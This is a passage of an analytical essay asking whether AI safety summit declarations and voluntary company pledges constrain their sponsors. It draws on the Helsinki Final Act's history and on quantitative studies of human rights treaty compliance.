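# Do Government-Convened AI Safety Summits and Voluntary Commitments Constrain Their Sponsors?

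## What these summits and pledges are, and how a non-binding text could constrain anyone

AI safety summits are international meetings at which governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks of advanced AI. The British government hosted the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later ones met in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Each ended in a joint statement by governments, and at Seoul sixteen companies also signed commitments of their own. Outside the summits, the US government has also obtained commitments from AI companies, twice under President Biden in 2023 and once under President Trump in September 2026.

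Almost none of these summit declarations and company pledges have legal force. A government that ignores a declaration breaks no treaty, and a company that drops its pledge owes no fine under it. These texts might still have some effect, since some people credit an earlier non-binding text, the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, with helping to end the Cold War.

### Sponsors, outside actors and the kinds of text

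A *sponsor* is a government that convenes a forum or backs a text, or a company that signs the text. At Bletchley Park, governments made statements about their own policies. In the first American round, recorded in the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), seven companies made eight promises, while the administration undertook only to develop an executive order and pursue legislation. So asking whether a sponsor kept its word could mean asking about Microsoft or Meta, or about the president. An *outside actor* is anyone else who uses the text, such as a legislator, a campaigner, a court, a regulator, a journalist, a rival firm or another state.

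A *declaration* is a joint political statement by governments that creates no legal duty. This usually shows in the verbs. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the countries "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans. The New Delhi text, reproduced in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, is weaker. Its endorsers "take note of" a charter that they describe as voluntary and non-binding. In the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025), officials filed the EU's approval of the Paris text under the initials "NBI", apparently for non-binding instrument. Some declarations go further. States endorsing the American-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) agreed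 on a list of things states "should" do, and added that they "will" implement the list and release information about how.

A *voluntary commitment* is a public promise, usually by a company to a government, that carries no penalty of its own, though another law may attach one. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the most demanding wording so far. It covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. "In the extreme", the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the threshold.

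Lawyers call both kinds of text *soft law*, meaning written norms that are intended to guide conduct but are not legally binding. The states at Helsinki wrote into the Final Act that it was not eligible for registration under Article 102 of the United Nations Charter, the article under which states register treaties. The OSCE, which grew out of the conference, described the Act as "not a treaty, but a politically binding agreement" in *Helsinki Final Act signed twenty years ago today* (1995). Trump used a similar phrase, "morally binding", for his 2026 accord with AI companies, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Both phrases imply that the text creates no legal duty but binds in some other way, which they leave undefined.

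The table below lists the main texts. Its signatory counts depend on the date, because countries often join after the ceremony. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration almost a year late. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023) counts 47 states endorsing the military declaration in November 2023, and *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (Akin Gump, 2024) counts 54 four months later. For New Delhi, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Fortune, 2026) counts 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China, while *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration on inclusive and cooperative* (CADE) counts 91. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024) contains the governments' text, which is separate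 from the promises companies made there. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Infosecurity Magazine) has the fullest list of the 2026 accord's terms.

| Date | Text | Convener | Signatories | What they undertook | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 August 1975 | Helsinki Final Act | European security conference, hosted by Finland | 35 states | Ten principles, among them inviolable frontiers and respect for human rights | OSCE |
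| 21 July 2023; second round 12 September | White House voluntary commitments | US government | 7 companies, then 8 more | Eight promises, including security testing before release and marking AI-generated content | White House |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | UK government | 28 countries and the EU | Build a shared understanding of frontier risks and national policies to match | UK government |
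| November 2023 | Political Declaration on military AI | US government | 54 states by March 2024 | Legal reviews, senior oversight, testing, and a means of disengaging faulty systems | Akin Gump |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration | UK and South Korea | 10 countries and the EU | International cooperation and dialogue on AI | Australian government |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | UK and South Korea | 16 companies | Publish a safety framework before the Paris summit | UK and Republic of Korea governments |
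| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris statement | France | Dozens of governments, without the US or the UK | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Council of the European Union |
| February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | India | 91 countries and organisations | Seven areas of voluntary cooperation, such as access to AI resources and skills | CADE |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord | US government | President Trump and 6 companies | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee | Infosecurity Magazine |

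### Three questions that are easy to run together

Arguments about summits often shift between three questions that can have different answers: whether the sponsor kept its promise, whether it did so because it had made the promise, and whether anyone else used the promise against it.

We can tell whether a sponsor kept a promise only if the promise was specific enough to break. A reader can check whether a company published a safety framework by February 2025, but it is much harder to say what a government would have to do to violate a resolution to "intensify and sustain" cooperation. Vague texts therefore have few recorded breaches, which is not evidence that they constrain their sponsors.

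A text *constrained* its sponsor if it caused the sponsor to do something it would not otherwise have done, or to hold back from something it would have done. Even a broken promise can involve some constraint. For example, a company that publishes a thin framework late has not kept its promise, but the promise still had an effect if the company would otherwise have published nothing.

A *backfire* occurs when outside actors use a text to impose a burden its sponsor never intended to accept, whether or not the sponsor complied with the text. For example, a legislator can quote a company's pledge to argue for a law the company opposes. The argument may be more persuasive if the company has kept the pledge, because that shows the promised action is feasible.

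### The selection effect

Suppose ten firms sign a pledge to have outsiders test their models before release, and eight of them already do this. A year later, the same eight are still doing it, so the sponsoring government can truthfully announce 80% compliance. If those eight would have continued anyway, the pledge had no effect. This is the *selection effect*, in which signatories look compliant because the firms that sign are those that already meant to comply.

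Comparing signatories with other firms doesn't fix the problem. Suppose ten other firms refused to sign, and only two of them use outside testers. The gap between the groups is sixty percentage points, but the pledge still had no effect, because the same gap existed before anyone signed.

Comparing compliance before and after a pledge is better, but it can still overstate or understate the pledge's effect. Suppose eight of ten signatories already used outside testing before the pledge. If all ten use it a year later, the two newcomers may have been reacting to a scandal or a customer's demand. The opposite error gets less attention: competition might have pushed three of the original eight to drop outside testing if the pledge hadn't stopped them. Compliance would then stay at 80%, even though the pledge changed what three firms in ten did. The pledge's effect is the difference between actual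 compliance and what compliance would have been without it. Nobody observes the second number, so researchers who have measured treaties and industry codes have had to estimate it indirectly.

AI pledges are very exposed to this. One of the 2023 promises was red-teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and the law firm note WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023) observed that many AI companies already did it. NEPM also reported that companies were already taking some of the steps in the 2026 accord, or had promised them before. The texts also repeat one another. The Seoul companies affirmed a list of "current best practices" that closely follows the eight White House promises of 2023. Nine of the sixteen had already made those promises in Washington, seven in the first round and two in the second, Cohere and IBM, which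 are listed in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). If one of those nine tests its models for security flaws, that is very weak evidence that the Seoul pledge changed its behavior. The published frameworks and danger thresholds were new, so they are the place to look for an effect.

### Five channels

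If a text with no penalty for breaking it changes behaviour, the pressure must come from something else. There are five main candidates, and each would leave different evidence.

*Reputation* is the most obvious channel. A company or government may keep a public promise because breaking it could lose the trust of customers, staff, investors or allies. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit, argues that companies take these stakes seriously but that the mechanism depends on governments and the public paying attention. Its main example is discouraging. Google said in 2018, after protests by its employees, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance; in 2021 it took on a $1.2 billion contract with Israel that suggested a turn back towards national security work; and in early 2025 it withdrew the promise, citing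 competition and geopolitics. This shows that a company can leave a pledge with little penalty, but the pledge may still have had an effect in the meantime, since Google may have passed up contracts without outsiders knowing. Good evidence for this channel would be an internal record of a sponsor dropping a plan for fear of exposure, or a measurable loss of customers or staff after a breach. Signatories behaving better where outsiders can watch them than where they can't would also point this way.

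*Domestic politics* puts pressure on governments through voters, opposition parties and officials. One form of this pressure is the *audience cost*, the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a public commitment and then backing down. James Fearon popularised the idea in 1994 in work on international crises. In his account, a leader who threatens another state and then retreats looks weak or unreliable to constituents, who punish the leader for it. The threat is more credible because the leader can foresee this punishment. Fearon argued that democracies generate larger audience costs than authoritarian states, and so signal their intentions better.

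This argument may not carry over directly to AI declarations, because people can't punish a retreat they never notice. International crises get heavy news coverage, whereas few voters could name anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The pressure may instead come from a narrower audience, such as a parliamentary committee or a ministry that already wanted the policy and can now cite the leader's signature. Evidence of such pressure would include opponents quoting the text in debate and a government then changing course, or surveys in which approval falls when people learn of the broken promise.

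*Courts and regulators* can give a voluntary text legal consequences that its signatories did not write into it. Wildeford describes one route through negligence cases, where courts often judge reasonable care by what similar companies do. If enough developers adopt a precaution that they first promised voluntarily, a developer that skips it becomes easier to sue. A regulator might also treat a broken public promise as a deception of customers. Such effects are unusually easy to check because the pledge would be cited in a complaint, settlement or judgment. Enforcement against an AI company or user is not enough by itself. For example, the US communications regulator fined a political consultant $6 million for robocalls that used a cloned voice of President Biden, but it applied a 1991 telephone law, and no AI pledge played any part.

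A text can also set up *institutions that outlive the event*. The Helsinki conference kept meeting for fifteen years after 1975, began to acquire permanent institutions in 1990 and became the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) in 1994. On a smaller scale, the governments at Seoul agreed to support further editions of a shared scientific report on AI risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Survival is weak evidence that an institution constrains governments, since it may last for decades because no government minds what it does. It is stronger evidence if the institution keeps its staff and mandate after the founding government has lost interest, and then does something that government dislikes.

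The last channel is *later legislation*. Lawmakers may turn a promise that companies have already made into a legal duty. Sponsors sometimes say they expect this. The White House called the 2023 commitments a "bridge to government action", and the signatories of the 2026 accord wrote that it might make sense to codify its steps over time. A resemblance between pledge and statute is weak evidence at best, because both may copy the same technical standard. It would be much stronger evidence if the drafters cited the pledge, or if the statute used a definition or threshold found only in the pledge. A voluntary commitment can also have the opposite effect, *forestalling*, in which it reduces the pressure for a binding law. Evidence of this would be officials or lobbyists citing the pledge as a reason not to legislate.

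### Spectacle or first step

Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie Europe, gives the fullest statement of the sceptical expectation in *The AI Governance Arms Race* (2024). She describes "AI summit pageantry", gatherings that produce symbolic declarations while governments compete to look like leaders. Besides the lack of penalties, she objects that companies can pick the guidelines they like from many overlapping voluntary texts, and that the display of activity can hide the lack of agreement on enforceable rules. Some coverage of the 2026 accord had the same tone. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

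Wildeford expects more from non-binding texts. He argues that good rules are hard to write in advance when the harms are poorly understood and the safeguards are new, and that a bad rule can do damage for decades. A voluntary period, in his view, lets companies find out what works. His precedent is aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations and regulators later built on them. For AI, one company's internal policy would lead to joint commitments like Seoul's, then to accepted industry practice, and then to law if companies lag or the practice proves too weak.

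The two positions are closer than they sound. Csernatoni accepts that voluntary commitments play a crucial role early on. Wildeford accepts that a company that keeps its promises can lose ground to one that doesn't, which gives each company a reason to cut corners even if all would prefer that nobody did. He also doubts that we will have decades with AI, as we did with aviation. They disagree about what usually happens next, which can be checked. If the texts are spectacle, they should stay vague, and sponsors should gradually stop following them once they become inconvenient. If they are a first step, later versions should be more definite, and some should become law.

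The newest case, the September 2026 accord, so far supports either answer. The accord contained no dates. Nine weeks later, on 3 December, the White House published some after the six companies met the administration's AI task force, including a deadline of 31 December for each company to hire an outside auditor. But the pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

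## The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a declaration used against the state that sought it

Unlike the 2026 accord, the Helsinki Final Act has a fifty-year record, and it is the best-known case of a declaration backfiring on its sponsor. The Soviet Union spent two decades asking for a European security conference. After it got one, its own citizens used the Act to accuse it of breaking its word. Historians agree on most of this story but disagree about how much the Act contributed to the collapse of communist rule in 1989.

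### What Moscow wanted and what it gave

The Soviet Union first proposed the conference in 1954. Hotta (2026), in *Towards a Pan-European Security*, traces the idea to the unsettled position of Germany. No peace treaty had confirmed the borders that the victors drew in 1945, and Moscow was trying, without success, to stop West Germany from rearming and joining NATO. Hotta finds that the Soviet leaders wanted a general declaration confirming Europe's territorial and political situation, with no other specific content. Their early proposals also excluded the United States. By 1970 they had dropped that condition, and Western governments used the opportunity to add their own subjects to the agenda, including human rights.

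By the time the conference opened in 1973, Moscow already had most of what it wanted. Bencsik (2025), in *CSCE, Helsinki*, a special issue of the Hungarian archival journal Betekintő, describes the treaties that West Germany signed between 1970 and 1973 with the Soviet Union, Poland, East Germany and Czechoslovakia, which declared the existing borders inviolable. The Final Act repeated this in a text that all the participating states signed. East Germany wanted the borders to be permanent, but West Germany insisted on a sentence allowing states to change frontiers peacefully and by agreement, which left room for German reunification in 1990. Hotta treats it as an open question why the Kremlin still pressed so hard for a summit.

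The Soviet Union's concessions were in two parts of the Final Act. In Principle VII, the participating states declared that they "will respect human rights and fundamental freedoms" (excerpt published by the Center for History and New Media). Bond (2025) points out in *The Helsinki Final Act at 50* that this principle also established a right of individuals to know and act on their rights, which dissidents found very useful. The other part was a set of humanitarian provisions, called the "third basket" because it followed those on security and on economics and science. Here governments agreed to "favourably consider" applications to visit relatives abroad, gradually simplify exit procedures, lower visa fees where necessary and improve conditions for foreign journalists. These commitments were weakly worded, but someone whose government wouldn't let her visit a relative abroad could cite a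 specific sentence.

Soviet leaders did see some danger in this. Badalassi and Snyder, in *The CSCE and the End of the Cold War*, quote a January 1974 message in which the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told the French president that Moscow would refuse if the West raised such issues "with the intention to shake our social regime". The Politburo hesitated, but according to Bencsik, the diplomat Anatoly Kovalev won it over with the support of Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who believed the concessions should exist only on paper.

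Moscow could reasonably expect the Act's human rights language to do it little harm. The Act created no legal duties, and Principle VI, on non-intervention in internal affairs, gave Moscow a ready answer to any complaint. Richardson-Little, Dietz and Mark, in *New Perspectives on Socialism and Human Rights in East Central Europe*, add that socialist governments did not initially find the language threatening, because official doctrine held that socialism realised human rights better than capitalism did. Between 1970 and 1975 the socialist countries of Europe ratified both of the United Nations' human rights covenants, ahead of Britain, France and the United States.

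Many Western observers judged the bargain the same way. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said the Soviets could write the humanitarian provisions "in Swahili" for all the difference it would make (Pap, 2025, *Deal-makers, Human Rights Activists, and the Everyday Politics of the Helsinki Process*). Michael Cotey Morgan cites a New York Times editorial from July 1975 that said the conference "should not have happened". Floribert Baudet quotes the Le Monde commentator André Fontaine, who called the Act a "diplomatic gadget which no one will read".

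### How outside actors used the text

Soviet newspapers printed the Final Act, and Badalassi and Snyder credit its publication with spurring independent activity across the bloc. The Eastern European signatories also published it at home, according to World History Commons. That made it awkward for these governments to treat citizens who quoted it as foreign propagandists.

On 12 May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a small group of activists founded what became the Moscow Helsinki Group in the Moscow apartment of Andrei Sakharov, another dissident physicist (National Security Archive, *Moscow Helsinki Group 40th Anniversary*, 2016). Its official name was the Public Group to Promote Fulfilment of the Helsinki Accords in the USSR, so its members were nominally helping the state keep its promises. They documented violations and passed the reports abroad. Activists set up similar groups in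 Ukraine and Lithuania that November, and in Georgia and Armenia the following year. In Czechoslovakia, the signatories of Charter 77, a petition of January 1977 whose spokesmen included the playwright Václav Havel, drew attention to the gap between what the government had signed at Helsinki and daily life.

The KGB's files are the best evidence that this caused problems for the Soviet government. Its first report to the Politburo about the Moscow group, Andropov's *Goals of Helsinki Groups*, dates from November 1976. According to the National Security Archive, Andropov accused the members of trying to cast doubt on Soviet sincerity in implementing the accords. He also reported that Orlov had pressed an American diplomat in Moscow to get the group official recognition and to have the US government use its material at the coming review conference in Belgrade. Andropov wrote that the KGB was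 taking measures "to compromise the members" and end their activities.

The Belgrade meeting of 1977–78 mattered because the states had agreed at Helsinki to meet again in two years and review how each was implementing the Act. They met again in Madrid from 1980 to 1983 and in Vienna from 1986 to 1989. The U.S. Helsinki Commission, made up of legislators and executive officials, had been monitoring implementation since 1976. It still exists, and it marked the Act's 50th anniversary in *Bipartisan Helsinki Commission Leadership Mark 50th Anniversary of Helsinki Final Act* (2025).

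The Belgrade meeting ended in stalemate, but it changed how Western governments behaved and led to a new organisation. Pap, summarising work by Andrei Zagorski, describes a shift under President Carter from raising individual cases confidentially to naming them in public. Arthur Goldberg, the American ambassador at Belgrade, told the congressional commission that the United States needed a private monitoring group like Moscow's, and he helped obtain the money for one. Snyder's *Symbolic Politics and the Cold War* (2009) follows that group, Helsinki Watch, which started with $400,000 from the Ford Foundation, a sum expected to last two years.

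The funders chose that period so the money would last until the end of the Madrid meeting, and Helsinki Watch planned to release its first reports on the day the meeting opened. Much of its material came from the Moscow group and similar monitors in the East. Its staff checked and compiled the reports, added photographs and personal stories, and took them to newspapers and Western delegations. In September 1979 its director, Jeri Laber, went to Moscow, using a book fair as cover, and photographed the activists in Sakharov's apartment. Life magazine later ran the pictures. When the Madrid meeting stretched to three years, Helsinki Watch became permanent, and it later grew into Human Rights Watch.

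Americans used the Act against their own government too. The NAACP, the civil rights organisation, cited Washington's human rights commitments abroad to demand attention to racial discrimination at home, according to research by Carl Bon Tempo that Pap describes. Immigration reformers invoked the Act's provisions on reuniting families. Helsinki Watch included abuses in the United States in its mandate because it thought its credibility depended on doing so.

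### The repression

In December 1975, four months after the signing, Andropov gave the Politburo figures on dissent. The National Security Archive reports 860 political prisoners and 63,108 people who had received "prophylactic treatment" between 1971 and 1974, meaning the KGB had summoned them and warned them to stop. Anatoly Chernyaev, a party official who heard about the briefing, wrote slightly different numbers in his diary: about 850 prisoners, 261 of them on charges of anti-Soviet propaganda, and 68,000 people warned. These figures predate the Moscow group, so they don't measure the response to it, but Andropov also told his colleagues that the authorities would have to keep jailing dissidents whatever foreigners thought.

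The KGB declared the Moscow Helsinki Group illegal three days after it formed, then mostly watched it for some months. Its approach had changed by 5 January 1977, the date of Andropov's memo *Stopping Helsinki Groups*. The KGB had begun searching members' homes, and the underground Chronicle of Current Events reported the searches at once. The KGB then arrested members including Orlov and the writer Alexander Ginzburg. In 1978 a Moscow court sentenced Orlov to seven years in labour camps and five in internal exile for anti-Soviet agitation. The evidence included his letters about human rights abuses. The few members still free disbanded the group in 1982. By 1985 the CIA judged that the authorities had "effectively repressed" open human rights activity.

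For the first ten years, there is strong evidence that the declaration backfired and little evidence that it constrained the Soviet government. It embarrassed the government but did not stop it from imprisoning the people who quoted it. The authorities watched the monitors for months before arresting them, which might reflect some reluctance to act before the Belgrade meeting but might equally reflect ordinary police work. Repression did, however, bring unwelcome publicity. Robert Bernstein, the chair of Helsinki Watch, said in 1979 that nothing had drawn more attention to abuses in the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia than the persecution of the monitors.

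Moscow freed Orlov in 1986 and sent him to the United States as part of the settlement of a spy scandal before the Reykjavik summit. Because his release was a trade between governments, it is hard to call it compliance. In 1990 the supreme court of the Russian republic annulled his conviction, finding that he had committed no crime by criticizing the state for failing to comply with international human rights agreements.

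### Did the Act help to end communist rule?

Thomas (2001) makes the strongest claim for the Act in *The Helsinki Effect*. He argues that the norms agreed at Helsinki changed the agenda of East-West relations and gave scattered opponents a common platform, which undermined one-party rule and contributed to the mostly peaceful revolutions of 1989. Political scientists call the general pattern a boomerang. A government signs for international advantage, its citizens appeal to the text, and foreign governments take up their complaints and press that government from outside. Thomas doesn't claim that the norms were the only cause, but he argues that they had an effect of their own, against the view that texts merely reflect the interests of powerful states.

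Snyder's *Human Rights Activism and the End of the Cold War* gives more weight to the people who carried the complaints. It argues that a network of activists across borders made human rights a central element in East-West diplomacy. This is easier to defend than the claim about 1989, because documents can be traced from Moscow to New York and on to delegates in Madrid. Several more steps would be needed to link that change in diplomacy to the fall of a government.

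Richardson-Little and colleagues dispute the argument's starting point, since Soviet dissidents were already invoking human rights in the late 1960s, and Polish Catholics and reform communists were doing so before 1975. Many of these people drew on socialist ideas of rights that their own governments had taught them. Robert Brier, whose work Bencsik summarises, argues that Helsinki did not create the dissident movements and that they played an almost negligible part in the fall of communism, given how easily the KGB crushed them.

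Other historians give economic explanations. Douglas Selvage finds that the Soviet Union, East Germany, Czechoslovakia and even Poland repressed their dissidents successfully until 1982. After that, he argues, these governments needed Western loans and trade, so the Helsinki commitments began to constrain them. Csaba Békés thinks historians have overrated the humanitarian provisions, and that the economic ones mattered more because of the debt and dependence that followed. East Germany is the clearest example. In 1983 West Germany arranged a loan of a billion marks with no written conditions on travel. By November 1984 East Germany had dismantled the automatic shooting devices on its border, and it harassed Western visitors less. It also let a further 40,000 people emigrate in 1984, though people seeking asylum in Western embassies had forced it to do so.

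Bencsik concludes that neither set of provisions would have been enough alone. He also notes that dissidents mostly appealed to Principle VII, while the concessions that creditors extracted almost all concerned travel and emigration. This mismatch is awkward for Thomas's argument.

Bond writes that the communist bloc started to take its Helsinki commitments on rights and democracy seriously only after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in Moscow in 1985. Oliver Bange, in a chapter that Pap reviews, argues that Gorbachev's government traded concessions on human rights for progress on military security. *Defining the Ideological ‘Enemy’*, a study of KGB reports, treats détente and the Helsinki conference as the main danger the KGB perceived in 1975–80, followed by Ronald Reagan's arms buildup in 1981–85 and Gorbachev's own reforms after that.

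These explanations are hard to separate because they overlap in time and may have caused one another. For example, the Act deserves little credit for Gorbachev's reforms if he pursued them for economic reasons or out of socialist conviction, but some if ten years of complaints had taught Soviet reformers to see repression as a liability. Von Saal (2014) leans towards giving it credit in *KSZE-Prozess und Perestroika in der Sowjetunion*, arguing that the Kremlin underestimated the Act and so faced mounting pressure to democratise. To settle the question, historians would want records of Soviet leaders changing a decision because of the Act, which dissidents' testimony can't provide.

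Comparing countries gives weak evidence of the Act's effect. Every member of the bloc signed the same text, but their policies differed. Hungary loosened its borders early, for economic reasons. Romania avoided pressure by pursuing self-sufficiency and tightening control, and Czechoslovakia kept a border regime nearly as harsh as Romania's despite Charter 77. These differences fit economic dependence better than they fit the text. Albania stayed out of the conference altogether, partly because its leaders thought stability at home required isolation. This was the selection effect in reverse, since the most nervous government declined to sign. Albanian communism fell shortly after the rest, so signing wasn't necessary for collapse, although the earlier collapses nearby surely contributed. With so few countries, this comparison can't measure the Act's effect in the way that statistical studies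 of human rights treaties attempt to.

### What made the use possible

The argument that the Final Act backfired on the Soviet Union doesn't depend on who is right about 1989. The record shows fairly well that backfiring required a text specific enough to be clearly violated. If the Act had promised only "respect for human rights," Soviet officials could have said, as they did, that socialism already respected them. A promise about family visits was harder to explain away, and the right to know and act on one's rights gave the monitors a basis for their work.

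The scheduled reviews gave activists a deadline, a place to send their reports and an audience of governments that had to attend. Bond calls the meetings of the first decade unproductive, whereas Bencsik reports that the Eastern bloc had to make significant concessions at Madrid. Even the stalemate at Belgrade led to another meeting, so a complaint that failed in 1978 could be raised again in 1980, and the Soviet Union could not end the discussion simply by waiting.

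People at home also had to monitor compliance, at great personal sacrifice. Most were already dissidents, and they had an existing network. When the state had jailed enough of them, groups abroad carried on with the information the monitors had gathered. Those groups still needed foreign governments that were willing to raise the cases. Badalassi and Snyder write that the Vienna meeting admitted non-governmental organisations in 1986, while Zagorski maintains that they never got direct access to the process; on either account, diplomats did the negotiating. It helped a great deal if the foreign governments had something the sponsor wanted. By 1983 West Germany could offer East Germany a billion marks, whereas Western delegates at Belgrade in 1977 had mostly been limited to embarrassing Moscow.

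## What studies of treaties, climate pledges and industry codes have measured

The Helsinki Final Act is a single case, and people remember it partly because it ended dramatically. To find out whether it was typical, we need studies that follow many promises, including forgotten ones. Researchers have done this for human rights treaties, climate pledges and the chemical industry's safety code. Human rights treaties are legally binding, unlike a summit declaration, but they have almost no enforcement, so a government that breaks one faces much the same pressures as a government that breaks a declaration.

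### Ratification without improvement

Hathaway (2002), in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, assembled records on genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties and the share of women in parliament for 166 countries over nearly forty years. She examined separately whether countries did what they had promised and whether they did it because they had promised.

Countries that had ratified a treaty usually had better ratings than countries that hadn't, but many of the worst offenders had ratified too. About half of the countries with no recorded genocide belonged to the Genocide Convention, and so did 47% of those in one of the most severe categories.

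To answer the second question, Hathaway had to estimate how each country would have behaved without the treaty. She predicted its rating in a given year from its rating the year before, its wealth, level of democracy, wars, population and several other factors. She also allowed for fixed differences between countries and for a general trend over time. Then she tested whether the number of years since ratification improved the prediction. For treaties open to all countries, it usually didn't. In the exceptions, ratification was associated with worse behaviour than expected. Members of the Genocide Convention had more genocide than the model predicted, though this result was statistically significant only when she allowed for fixed differences between countries. The association between the Torture Convention and more torture was significant only without that allowance.

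Full democracies did somewhat better. Those that ratified had more women in parliament than expected and, for one treaty, better civil liberties. Under a slightly looser definition of democracy, they also had less genocide. But they had more torture than expected, and only the genocide result held when Hathaway widened the group to all countries scoring 6 or more out of 10 for democracy.

She doesn't conclude that treaties cause abuse, because governments with worse practices may be more inclined to ratify, and she could not find an outside variable that would let her correct for this. She does suggest how a treaty might do harm. A government that ratifies a treaty shows other countries where it stands, and if nobody checks its conduct, it gets credit for the stance alone. It may then face less pressure to make difficult changes. This resembles forestalling, with a treaty in place of a company's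 pledge.

Some of her figures support this reading. Countries that join the Torture Convention can also opt into Article 21, which lets other member states file complaints against them. Among countries scoring 6 or more for democracy, the two rates of acceptance looked like this:

| Recorded torture (1 = least, 5 = most) | Ratified the Torture Convention | Accepted complaints under Article 21 |
| --- | --- | --- |
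| 1 | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 60% | 33% |
| 3 | 47% | 18% |
| 4 | 40% | 8% |
| 5 | 51% | 2% |

The countries with the most torture joined the convention about as often as those with the least, but they almost never accepted the complaints procedure. They seem to have expected complaints to cause them more trouble than the promise itself. The right-hand column also shows the selection effect. Countries that accepted Article 21 had much better records, but Hathaway found no sign that accepting it improved those records. If an AI pledge came with real outside checking, its signatories would probably also have good records, because those already behaving well would be more willing to sign.

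Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005), in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, reached a similar result for 153 states between 1976 and 1999. They used the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International to score each state from 1 to 5 on political imprisonment, torture, disappearances and political killings. States that had ratified more of the six core United Nations treaties had worse scores than their wealth, democracy, trade, population and past record would predict. When each treaty was analyzed separately, longer membership was associated with worse scores for five of the six, but the association for the convention on racial discrimination was too weak to distinguish from zero. Guatemala had ratified all six treaties by 1992, and its repression reached an extreme level in 1994 and 1995.

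Their other main finding, a more hopeful one, is that states whose citizens belonged to more international non-governmental organisations (NGOs) had better scores in every version of the model. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call the combination a "paradox of empty promises". They argue that governments sign for show, but their signatures help make human rights a respectable standard, and campaigners then hold them to it. They cite Thomas's book on Helsinki as a similar argument.

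I think this result supports the Helsinki story less than it appears to. By the study's own account, NGO pressure works whether or not a state has ratified anything, so the result doesn't show that a government's signature gave campaigners extra leverage over that government. Some of the causation may also run the other way, because repressive governments tend to stop their citizens from joining foreign organisations.

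### A yardstick that moves

Both studies rely heavily on annual reports by monitors. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that these reports became stricter. Monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and classed more acts as abuse. For example, Guatemalan state agents often made opponents disappear in the 1960s and 1970s, but Amnesty, which began by documenting political prisoners, didn't record the practice until 1976. In 1999 the European Court of Human Rights held that some acts it had previously classed as "inhuman and degrading treatment" could count as torture in future. So a country that behaved the same way in 1980 and 2005 could get a worse score in 2005. It would also have ratified more treaties by then, so a simple regression would make it look as if the treaties had led to more abuse.

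To correct for this, Fariss needed a measure that didn't drift, so he used records of mass killings and political executions, which their compilers keep revising as information comes in. His model combines these records with the scores from the annual reports and lets the strictness of the reports change from year to year. Using data from 1949 to 2010, he estimates that governments' respect for people's physical safety has improved since a low point in the mid-1970s.

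Fariss then ran the same regression on the Torture Convention twice, changing only the measure of abuse. Ratification was associated with more abuse under the old measure and less under the new one. The difference between the two results is statistically significant (p < 0.004), but the association with less abuse is only weakly distinguishable from zero (p < 0.098). Fariss notes that the regression can't establish cause, since governments that respect rights may be more likely to ratify. He made a broader case for a positive relationship between ratification and compliance in *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017).

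Cingranelli and Filippov dispute the correction, questioning whether the standard changed and whether mass killing belongs on the same scale as other abuses. Fariss defends his model in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time* (2019). The second objection seems important to me. A government might stop massacring people while its police beat prisoners as often as before. The model could then wrongly infer from the fall in killings that the torture reports had become stricter.

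One result in the earlier work suggests that Fariss is at least partly right. When Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui allowed for differences between years, which would absorb some of any general rise in strictness, the harmful effect of ratification shrank and was no longer statistically significant. They also checked for reporting bias. They drew a random sample of 15 states and, for those that had ratified the Torture Convention, compared State Department reports from three years before ratification with reports from three years after. The reports hadn't become systematically longer or more detailed. This is some evidence that ratifying doesn't attract extra scrutiny, but six years is too short to detect a rise in strictness over decades.

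Anyone who scores AI companies on their pledges could run into the same problem faster. Evaluators are still learning what a good safety test looks like, so a company's score might fall between 2023 and 2026 even if its practices stayed the same.

### Courts and movements at home

Beth Simmons argues in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that averages across all countries hide the effect of human rights treaties, which depends on whether people at home can use them. In her account, ratification can put an issue on a government's agenda, give litigants a law to cite in domestic courts, and give campaigners a reason to organise. She expects little change in stable democracies, where people mostly have these rights already, or in stable autocracies, where courts aren't independent and organising is dangerous. She expects the largest effect in countries that are neither, and her results broadly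 match this, including for torture.

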